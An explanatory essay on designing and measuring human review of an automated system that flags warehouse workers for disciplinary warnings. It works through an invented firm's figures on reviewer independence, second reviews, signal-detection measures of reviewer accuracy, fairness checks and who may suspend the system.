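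The firm should therefore correct the measure before it changes the threshold. If 40 flags a month come from the same safety check, excluding the time spent on that check from the calculation saves 30 hours of review.

When some flags have to lapse, the firm should review the most serious ones and draw lots for the rest. If a reviewer chose which flags lapsed, she could pick her friends' flags.

### Who reviews

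Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if four conditions hold. The table applies them to the invented firm.

| Condition | What it means | What the firm provides |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what happens | Her rejection blocks the letter in the software |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the case and her options | Scanner logs, checklists, phone numbers and 45 minutes |
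| Self-control | She can stay attentive and carry out her decision | A few files a day, with other work in between |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to do the job properly | No target that depends on the number of warnings |

Ibrahim Diallo's director knew the computer was wrong but had no power to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn of options that only seem to exist, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A firm can test for this by rejecting a dummy flag and checking whether the letter it would trigger still goes out.

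They derive the conditions by argument, not experiment, and don't say how much of each is enough. But the conditions are useful for deciding who deserves blame. On their account, someone who meets the first three is morally responsible for the result, so a firm that denies its reviewer time or authority can't fairly hold her responsible for a wrong approval. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone but had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than participants who had a meaningful choice.

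The worker's line manager often knows the most about the case but has a conflict of interest, because she also has to meet output targets. She is better suited to giving evidence than to deciding the case. The invented firm could train three experienced people from other sites and give each of them 50 hours a month, or about three files a day. Sterz and colleagues recommend training that exposes people to real errors the system has made, so the firm could use past flags that turned out to be wrong.

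Splitting up the work also makes it less monotonous. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

A reviewer who first sees the system's score of 61 may settle on a judgement close to it. The firm can hide the score and the recommended penalty until she has written down her own judgement. She would base it on the units packed, the hours worked and what the worker was doing, then compare it with the system's conclusion and explain any change of mind.

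Medical experiments give this some support. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice did better than those who saw the advice along with the patient's details. They processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) likewise found that AI improved counts of events in sleep recordings much more when participants used it as a later quality check, although they preferred to have it from the start.

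Other results are less favourable. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 85% with AI as a first opinion and 82% with it as a second, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI first did clearly better on final diagnoses and next steps. *Who Goes First?* found that veterinary radiologists who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it.

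These findings are consistent with each other if judging first mainly makes people more independent of the system. The AI in the clinicians' trial scored 87% by itself, so the clinicians had little to gain from being independent of it. Independence should help at the invented firm, where 65% of flags are wrong, but the same procedure could do harm if the firm improved its system until only 13% were wrong.

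The quality of a first judgement also depends on the evidence behind it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer 82% of the time when they had little confidence in their own, but only 36% when they were very confident. The reviewer should therefore make her phone calls before she commits to a judgement.

Hiding the score makes reviews slower. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, several studies found that radiologists read scans faster when they saw the computer's marks from the start, with only slightly worse results. Hiding the score also doesn't fully blind reviewers, because they know that every file in the queue was flagged. The firm could mix in 20 files of workers who weren't flagged, which would add 15 hours of review a month.

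### Evidence from outside the system and reasons for every decision

Hiding the score does little good if the reviewer works only from the system's data. Before she can approve a flag, she should need at least one piece of evidence from outside the system, such as a supervisor's account, a signed checklist or the worker's explanation.

In child-welfare services, staff were less likely to follow a risk-scoring tool when a glitch caused it to show them a wrong score (Fogliato and De-Arteaga, 2022). But even when staff look at context, they may not use scores carefully. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle.

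The design of the review form matters too. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which ratings on several factors led to better use of AI than a single overall score. Reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help, so adding "You are accountable for this decision" to the form would probably not help either.

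Many firms ask for a written explanation only when a reviewer rejects an output. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after an override may let a bad output through instead. Beck and colleagues found that participants who had to enter a correction accepted more errors. The invented firm can avoid this by requiring the same evidence and form for approvals and rejections. Approving a flag then takes 45 minutes, the same as rejecting it, so the reviewer saves no time by agreeing with the system.

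Besides asking about the hours without scans, the form could ask what would make the flag wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be mistaken. The versions that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating, so the firm should expect complaints and some copied and pasted answers.

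People may also check more when they have to explain a decision, though the evidence is mixed. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in a simulator, the pilots' performance showed no significant difference. Written reasons are still worth having, because the next reviewer can check them and a court may ask for them.

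### When a second reviewer helps

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a way to combine two people and an AI. One person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, that is the decision, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers applied this rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on matters such as skin cancer and fake videos. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person had to break a tie in 22% to 49% of cases.

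This rule would be a bad choice for the invented firm. The AI in those datasets was right 77% of the time, and when it was wrong, the tie-break rule did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. The firm's flags are right only 35% of the time. Suppose each reviewer judges 80% of files correctly and independently of the other. To stop a wrong flag under the tie-break rule, both reviewers have to reject it:

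0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of wrong flags stopped

If the firm instead sends a letter only when both reviewers approve it, either of them can stop a wrong flag:

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of wrong flags stopped

For all 200 flags, the results would be:

| Rule | Undeserved warnings | Deserved warnings missed | Files for the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 26 | 14 | 0 |
| Second reviewer breaks ties with the system | 47 | 3 | 118 |
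| Both reviewers must approve | 5 | 25 | 82 |

Requiring both approvals makes the fewest mistakes here and takes less of the second reviewer's time than the tie-break rule. If the flags were right 77% of the time, the order would reverse, with about 23 mistakes under the tie-break rule and 57 when requiring both approvals.

The second reviews would still take about 62 hours a month, and the firm would miss more than a third of the deserved warnings. That is a lot to accept for a written warning but reasonable for a dismissal, where a mistake means someone loses their job. Second reviews of the 10 dismissal flags take at most seven and a half hours.

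In practice, two reviewers are never fully independent. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* notes that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them. For example, if both reviewers trust the payroll hours, neither will find the safety check.

People may also put in less effort when they know that someone else has checked. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search simulated mammograms for a hidden letter, alone or in pairs. Pairs found more of the letters than people working alone. Second checkers who could see a reliable partner's marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first checkers. Pairs did about equally well with and without visible marks. But in an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, where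 people had other tasks to do at the same time, second checkers who saw the first result checked substantially less.

The firm should hide the first reviewer's conclusion from the second, because colleagues may be even harder to contradict than machines. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader corrected a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI as when it came from a person.

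### Protecting reviewers who reject flags

Reviewers need protection, because rejecting 130 flags a month will annoy some people. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms from penalising people for overriding automated decisions, and other employers can adopt the same rule. The invented firm's reviewers should report to someone without an output target, and no manager should set a quota for approvals. A supervisor who disagrees with a rejection should need new evidence to reopen the case, so that she can't keep resubmitting the same name until someone gives in.

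The firm also needs to decide in advance what happens if a worker it keeps on later causes an accident. It should judge the reviewer by whether she gathered the evidence and gave reasons, not by the outcome alone.

There is little direct evidence on how much such protection changes reviewers' decisions. It also makes it harder to remove a reviewer who overrides badly. The protection should therefore cover honest decisions that follow the procedure, but not favouritism or decisions made without opening the file.

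### Three months of oversight work

Even a protected reviewer may stop reading carefully if the work is dull and seems pointless. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. This was action research, in which researchers change a working practice and study what happens.

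The tutors read anonymised conversations between the assistant and 159 students, and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week, on top of teaching and grading. They saw the conversations only afterwards, so they were on the loop. A researcher attended twelve weekly meetings, and the team held workshops after six and twelve weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

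At the first workshop, the tutors said they had enough freedom and could manage the workload, but found the task repetitive. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Their biggest concern was that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. For the first two months the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect the assistant.

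In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What it did | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations, for example by length | Tutors valued the control and could pick more interesting cases |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Useful, but tutors wanted it more often |
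| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Little discussed; one tutor used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student | Made their help more direct, but students could not reply |
| Revised assistant | Changed the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' comments | Showed that comments could matter, but doubts remained |

Afterwards, seven of the eight tutors rated mastery higher, meaning how well they understood the task and their effect on it, and the eighth rated it the same as before. But all except one rated their connection with other people the same or lower, although they had praised the sharing feature. Faas and colleagues suggest that the feature may have made them notice what the job lacked.

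These changes in ratings are weak evidence because only eight tutors took part and they used the new interface for only about three weeks. The study also examined how the tutors experienced the work, not whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes. Its most useful finding is that the tutors gave contradictory feedback because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. They asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues conclude that software can display such a standard, but somebody has to set it and take responsibility for it.

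The invented firm can apply this with little extra work. It already has written criteria, and each month it can tell its reviewers which letters they stopped and what the owner of the standard changed as a result. The three reviewers could meet for an hour to compare closed cases, but they should not discuss open ones, because the second opinion has to stay independent. The firm should not copy the filter, even though it was popular. Choosing which chats to read is harmless in a statistics course, but a reviewer who could choose which disciplinary flags to read could protect her friends.

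### One dismissal flag from alert to decision

On a Monday, the invented firm's system flags a packer for dismissal. He has two written warnings, and last month he packed 16,000 units in 160 paid hours, a rate of 100 an hour against the standard of 110. The flag enters a queue and has no other effect. His pass still works, and the flag lapses if nobody decides on it within 14 days.

On Tuesday, a reviewer from another site opens the file. It lists his units and hours but leaves out the score, the recommendation and the earlier warnings. She finds signed checklists for 12 hours of safety checks and takes those hours out:

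16,000 ÷ 148 ≈ 108

The packer's supervisor is on holiday, and the stand-in confirms the checks but knows of nothing else. The packer tells the reviewer that his scanner kept failing, but the equipment log shows no faults that month. She writes down that he was slightly below the standard, then looks at the system's recommendation and the two warnings, and approves the dismissal. Under "What would make this flag wrong?" she enters "Other duties that the stand-in didn't know about". The review takes her 55 minutes.

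Because this is a dismissal, a second reviewer gets the same file without the first reviewer's conclusion. He reaches the regular supervisor the following Monday and learns that the packer spent 8 hours training two new colleagues. The packer had not mentioned the training because he assumed the firm had a record of it.

16,000 ÷ 140 ≈ 114

The second reviewer takes 50 minutes to check the dates with one of the trainees and reject the flag. Since both reviewers have to approve a dismissal, his rejection ends the case. The firm tells the packer the result and the figures behind it, and reports the missing training hours to the owner of the packing standard. It then recalculates the months behind the packer's two warnings in the same way. One of those months was also above 110, so the firm withdraws that warning.

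## Measuring whether the review works and correcting the system

The packer in the last example kept his job because a reviewer happened to reach the supervisor who knew about the training. The firm can't tell from one case how often its reviewers miss such facts. To find out, it has to compare their decisions with the right answers across many flagged cases.

### Why the override rate is a poor guide

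The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, because the software logs every rejection. Suppose two of the invented firm's reviewers, Marta and Joel, each handle 200 flags in a month, 130 of them wrong. Marta reads the files, but Joel has stopped reading them and rejects 35% of flags at random.

| | Marta | Joel (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 35% | 35% |
| Wrong flags rejected | 60 of 130 | 45.5 of 130 |
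| Right flags rejected | 10 of 70 | 24.5 of 70 |
| Undeserved warnings sent | 70 | 84.5 |
| Share of rejections that were correct | 86% | 65% |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell them apart. Checking whether the rejections were correct helps, but Joel's record could still look respectable. His rejections are right 65% of the time simply because 65% of the flags are wrong.

Marta's review isn't good either. She lets 70 wrong flags through, so 54% of the 130 letters she approves are undeserved.

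A very low override rate is just as hard to interpret. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The recommendations may have been good, or the officers' checks may have been what Kasneci and Kasneci call "ceremonial review" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026).

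The rate becomes more useful once the firm knows how often the system is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software testing, recommends comparing the two figures, since someone who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing it. At the invented firm, 70 rejections can stop at most 70 of the 130 wrong flags, so at least 60 must have got through. But this minimum is the same for Marta and Joel.

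### Sensitivity and the threshold for rejecting

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose measuring reviewers with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she tells wrong flags from right ones) from her criterion (how much evidence she requires before she rejects a flag).

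The calculation starts from Marta's hit rate (*H*), the share of wrong flags she rejects, and her false-alarm rate (*F*), the share of right flags she rejects:

*H* = 60 ÷ 130 ≈ 0.46

*F* = 10 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.14

The function Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, where 0.5 becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. Sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion (*c*) are then

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*) ≈ −0.10 + 1.07 = 0.97

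*c* = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)] ≈ −½ × (−0.10 − 1.07) ≈ 0.58

Joel rejects 35% of wrong flags and 35% of right ones, so his *d′* is 0 and he can't tell them apart. A reviewer with a *d′* of 2 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting flags would reject 84% of the wrong ones and 16% of the right ones.

Marta's positive *c* means that she leans towards approving. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. If both mistakes count equally, Marta should reject a flag once the evidence is at least 70 ÷ 130 ≈ 0.54 times as likely to come from a wrong flag as from a right one. That corresponds to a criterion of

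*c* = ln(0.54) ÷ 0.97 ≈ −0.64

| | Wrong flags approved | Right flags rejected | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta now (*d′* = 0.97, *c* = 0.58) | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Same sensitivity, best threshold | 17 | 39 | 56 |
| *d′* raised to 2, best threshold | 12 | 17 | about 30 |

So Marta could make far fewer mistakes just by rejecting warnings more readily, though this would also let off 39 people who merit one. The firm should find out what stops her. Perhaps rejecting takes longer, or she expects trouble from a supervisor. To reduce both kinds of mistake, she needs better evidence or more time to gather it.

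*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that common measures of performance and of agreement with an AI do not show whether a tool's design has changed how much evidence people demand. An employer that tracks only accuracy could therefore miss such a change.

### Finding the right answers

These calculations need the right answers, which the firm doesn't normally have. It can get some by using seeded cases, which are files with a known answer mixed into a reviewer's ordinary work. The EDPS describes this practice in X-ray security screening, where software inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they caught each one.

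The invented firm could build seeded cases from old flags that a full investigation has settled, changing the names and dates. The cases need to include correct flags as well as wrong ones, or a reviewer who rejected every flag would get a perfect score.

Disciplinary files are harder to fake than X-ray images, because a good reviewer phones people. If Marta calls a supervisor about a packer who doesn't exist, she will learn that the case is fake. To prevent this, the firm could brief a supervisor at another site to answer with the facts of the old case. Or it could put all the evidence in the file, but this would test only how Marta weighs evidence, not whether she finds it. Many of the firm's flags are wrong because of facts missing from the file, so she could do well on complete files and still miss most of the wrong flags in her real queue.

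Small tests also give imprecise results. If Marta rejects 9 of 20 seeded wrong flags, her hit rate is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 66%. If she rejects 10 out of 10, the formula for *d′* gives infinity. The usual correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, which makes her hit rate 10.5 ÷ 11, or about 95%.

The blind second review that the firm already uses for dismissals is easier to arrange. If the firm extends it to some of Marta's other files, it can look into the cases where the two reviewers disagree, though it won't learn about mistakes that both make.

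The best check is to reinvestigate a random sample of flags from scratch. Someone who had no part in the original decisions could take 20 of the month's 200 flags and spend two hours on each, talking to trainees and colleagues as well as the supervisor. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example sampling rate and recommends including different kinds of outcome, so the sample should contain approvals as well as rejections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the system, to detect rubber-stamping.

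One month's sample would contain about 13 wrong flags. If Marta had rejected 6 of them, her true hit rate could be from 23% to 71%. After six months she might have rejected 36 of 78, which would narrow the range to 35–57%. If three reviewers shared the flags, the firm would need about three times as long to measure each reviewer's hit rate as precisely.

Even a two-hour investigation can reach the wrong answer, since witnesses forget and people disagree about what merits a warning. The firm should have two investigators independently judge some of the same files to see how much it can trust the answers.

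### Testing on real people

A seeded case must never put a false accusation in a real worker's file. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies only where this doesn't affect individuals or make operators perform worse. The firm therefore has to block the letter for every seeded file and keep the results out of the system's training data.

Reviewers are staff too, so a monthly accuracy score for Marta carries the same risks as a packer's score. The firm should tell reviewers that it uses test files, without saying which ones, and agree with their representatives on how it may use the results. Giving feedback after each test seems fair and useful, but disciplining someone for catching 9 out of 20 does not, because such a score can establish little.

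The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers give misleading information to reviewers who disagree with the AI. This could reveal which reviewers give in too easily. But reviewers who know that some explanations are fake may start to doubt real workers, so I would limit such tests to training sessions.

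Checks on past decisions raise a different problem, because the harm may already have happened. If the investigators find that a letter was undeserved, the firm should withdraw it immediately. If 7 of the 13 letters sampled in a month were undeserved, about 63 of the 117 unchecked letters probably were too. The firm can't consider the matter settled after withdrawing the seven, even though it doesn't know which of the other letters were undeserved.

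There is little evidence on how much any of these tests improves disciplinary review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. The tests are still worth running as measurements, even if they don't make reviewers more careful.

### Time, agreement and power

Review times can reveal files that nobody read properly, but an average can hide them. If half of the reviews take 5 minutes and the other half take 85, the average is the planned 45 minutes. The firm should instead count the reviews that took less than, say, 15 minutes and look at what evidence those files contain. It should not set reviewers a time target, because they could meet it by leaving a file open without reading it.

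Agreement between reviewers can also mislead. Two people who each reject 5% of flags at random agree on about 90% of files:

0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.905

Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each reject 35% of flags and agree on 80% of files. They would agree on 54.5% by chance, so their kappa is (0.80 − 0.545) ÷ 0.455, or about 0.56. A low kappa often means the criteria are vague, but reviewers with a high kappa can still be wrong.

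Kasneci and Kasneci argue that organisations should test reviewers' actual power instead of just recording that a review took place. An organisation should check that reviewers have the time, evidence and authority they need, and find out whether they were able to change outcomes. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data, but an employer can easily apply the idea.

The invented firm could follow Marta's 70 rejections for two months. If 58 workers hear nothing more, 5 get the letter anyway and 7 are flagged again for the same shifts, only 83% of her rejections had a lasting effect. Neither the override rate nor *d′* would show this, because both measure only her decisions, not what happened to the workers afterwards.

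### Checking results against the stated values

The firm has also promised fairness and safety, and it can break those promises even if its reviewers improve. To check fairness, it first has to decide what to compare. Suppose the 130 letters in Marta's month went to these workers:

| | Night shift | Day shift |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Warnings | 40 (4.0%) | 90 (3.0%) |
| Undeserved warnings | 10 (1.0%) | 60 (2.0%) |

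Night workers get warnings more often, but day workers are twice as likely to get an undeserved one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that anyone looking for unfair outputs has to choose a standard of fairness. The firm should choose one before it sees the figures, or it will be tempted to pick whichever standard it meets. Undeserved warnings seem closer to what most people mean by unfair treatment, although the firm can only estimate how many there are from the sample it re-investigated.

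Small groups make this harder. Suppose 100 workers have told the firm about a disability, and 5 of them get a warning this month, compared with 125 of the other 3,900. The rates are 5.0% and 3.2%, but the gap could easily be due to chance. If disabled workers faced the same risk as everyone else, 5 or more of them would still get a warning in about 23% of months. One warning more or less changes their rate by a percentage point.

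If the gap lasted all year, disabled workers would get 60 warnings, compared with about 39 under equal treatment. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, though the evidence is weaker than it looks if the same few people get warnings repeatedly. According to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*, the UK regulator advises employers who automate hiring to consider monthly reviews for bias. A monthly check makes sense here too, if the firm also adds up the figures across months. The firm shouldn't wait for statistics when a single file shows that someone got a warning for attending medical treatment.

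The obvious measure of safety is the injury rate. If the firm normally has 12 injuries a month and changes the packing standard, a fall to 8 the next month proves little, because chance alone would produce 8 or fewer in about one month in six. A fall from 144 injuries in one year to 96 in the next would be much stronger evidence, especially if sites that kept the old standard saw no change. Workers with two warnings may also hide their injuries, which would lower the recorded rate.

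Skipped safety checks are more common than injuries, so they give an earlier sign of trouble. The firm could randomly sample 100 shifts worked by people without a flag and look for the signed checklists. If 12 are missing, the share missing across all such shifts is probably between 7% and 20%. This is also the only measure here that covers workers who avoid flags by skipping the safety check.

The reasons for rejected flags show what to correct, and ICO recommends logging them. But the log covers only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose these were the causes of the 130 wrong flags:

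| Cause | Flags Marta rejected | Flags she approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Training colleagues | 8 | 45 | 53 |
| Faulty equipment | 12 | 15 | 27 |

Training causes slightly more wrong flags than the safety check, but Marta usually misses them because no document records the training. Her log therefore makes the safety check look like the main problem by far and training look minor. The random sample would reveal the wrong flags she misses.

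Numbers can't show whether a result is acceptable to the people affected. In *Modular oversight methodology*, Kyriakou and Otterbacher propose having a varied group of people judge a system's outputs against their own perceptions and values. Each quarter, the invented firm could show a few anonymised cases to a panel of workers from several sites. They know the job, so they may object to things no one thought to measure.

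### Who can change or stop the system

Someone has to act on these findings. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, analyses oversight as a form of organisational control. On this account, a person who approves each output is part of the control system and so can't also oversee it. The overseer has to be outside that system, watch how the software and its reviewers perform together, and be able to change or withdraw them.

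Salgado-Criado also interviewed ten managers in Spain. One described a hotel algorithm that chose photos for travel websites and too often picked young girls in swimming pools. The photos brought in bookings, so the hotel would have had no reason to intervene based on sales figures alone, but it adjusted the algorithm because the photos didn't suit its image. Most of the systems in the study did low-risk work such as pricing, and the study did not measure whether the oversight succeeded.

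Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use "oversight" more broadly, so the disagreement is mostly about terms. They describe separate layers of oversight for reviewers who correct single outputs, people who redesign the system, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties.

Oversight in theory includes the power to modify, suspend or end the use of a system, as Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025) puts it in a report on public benefits. The invented firm could divide that power as follows:

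| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a flag | The reviewer | The evidence does not support a warning |
| Hold all letters for two working days | Any reviewer | Several flags seem to share a fault |
| Change the measure or threshold | The owner of the packing standard | One cause seems to produce 20 or more wrong flags a month |
| Suspend disciplinary flags | The head of safety, who has no output target | Three or more undeserved letters turn up in the monthly sample |
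| Withdraw the system | The board, after hearing workers' representatives | The system fails two retests in a row |

The EDPS's checklist calls the power to halt a whole system "stop-the-line" authority and says operators must be able to use it without reprisal. A two-day halt gives enough time to look for a common fault and does little harm if it turns out to be a mistake.

The rule for suspension has to work with a small sample. If 10% of all letters were undeserved, a sample of 13 would still contain three or more in about 13% of months, so the firm would sometimes suspend a system that was doing fairly well. With Marta's rate of 54%, the firm would suspend the system more than 99% of the time. The firm could reduce false alarms by checking more letters, but a needless pause causes only some delay, while if the firm fails to pause a faulty system, it sends out dozens of undeserved warnings.

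The owner of the standard should record every change to it, the reason and the expected effect. Otherwise someone could make the figures look better by lowering the threshold until the system flags few people, without correcting the faulty measure.

While the software is suspended, the firm needs another way to deal with poor work. The ICO recommends having a fallback, such as a manual process, and agreeing how long it can be used while developers fix the fault. Supervisors at the invented firm could raise concerns themselves, with the same evidence and review as before. The firm should also check a sample of the supervisors' warnings, because these may be no more accurate than the software's.

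EDPS's checklist goes further and says that an organisation shouldn't put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The invented firm's system fails that test as a source of warnings, because 65% of its flags are wrong. The firm could still use the flags to decide whose work to look at, as long as a flag had no effect on the worker's record unless a reviewer confirmed it.

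### When to test again

Correcting the system changes what the earlier measurements mean. Suppose the firm takes safety checks out of the packing rate, which removes all 50 wrong flags they caused. Marta now gets 150 flags and treats the rest exactly as she did before:

| | Before the correction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 130 | 80 |
| Marta's override rate | 35% | 20% |
| Her hit rate | 46% | 25% |
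| Her *d′* | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Undeserved warnings | 70 | 60 |

Marta hasn't changed, but she seems to have become much worse at her job because the correction removed the mistakes she found easiest to spot. Most of the remaining mistakes involve training. The change was worth making because fewer workers get undeserved warnings. The firm now needs to add training hours to the files and test the review again.

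A vendor's update can have a similar effect without anyone at the firm requesting it. The EDPS recommends re-evaluating human oversight whenever the system changes, because a change in its logic can make reviewers' training obsolete. The Platform Work Directive requires an evaluation at least every two years, but that minimum would be far too infrequent for software that changes every few months.

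Before installing an update, the firm can run the old and new versions on the same past month. Some systems' results vary slightly between runs even without an update, so the firm should also run the old version twice. *Beyond accuracy* recommends this combination for further research, with versions held fixed and runs repeated unchanged. Suppose the two runs of the old version differ on 4 flags, but the new version no longer flags 60 of the 200 workers the old one flagged, and flags 60 others instead. Both versions could still be 96.5% accurate, but nobody has tested how well Marta reviews the 60 new flags.

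A full retest is expensive. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare it with simple checklists, which cost less but can make oversight look effective without showing that it works. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding a practical test where the result is unclear. They also point out that staff changes, as well as software updates, raise the question of when to test again.

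The invented firm could reserve full retests for updates that change more than 10 flags, new measures or thresholds, and new kinds of work. Each retest would use seeded cases based on the new version's mistakes, and the firm would then double its sample sizes for two months. New reviewers would take the seeded test before handling real files.

These checks don't work if the vendor can change the model without notice. The contract should require notice of every update and let the firm keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one. If the vendor refuses, the firm should hold all disciplinary letters after each update until it has tested the new version.
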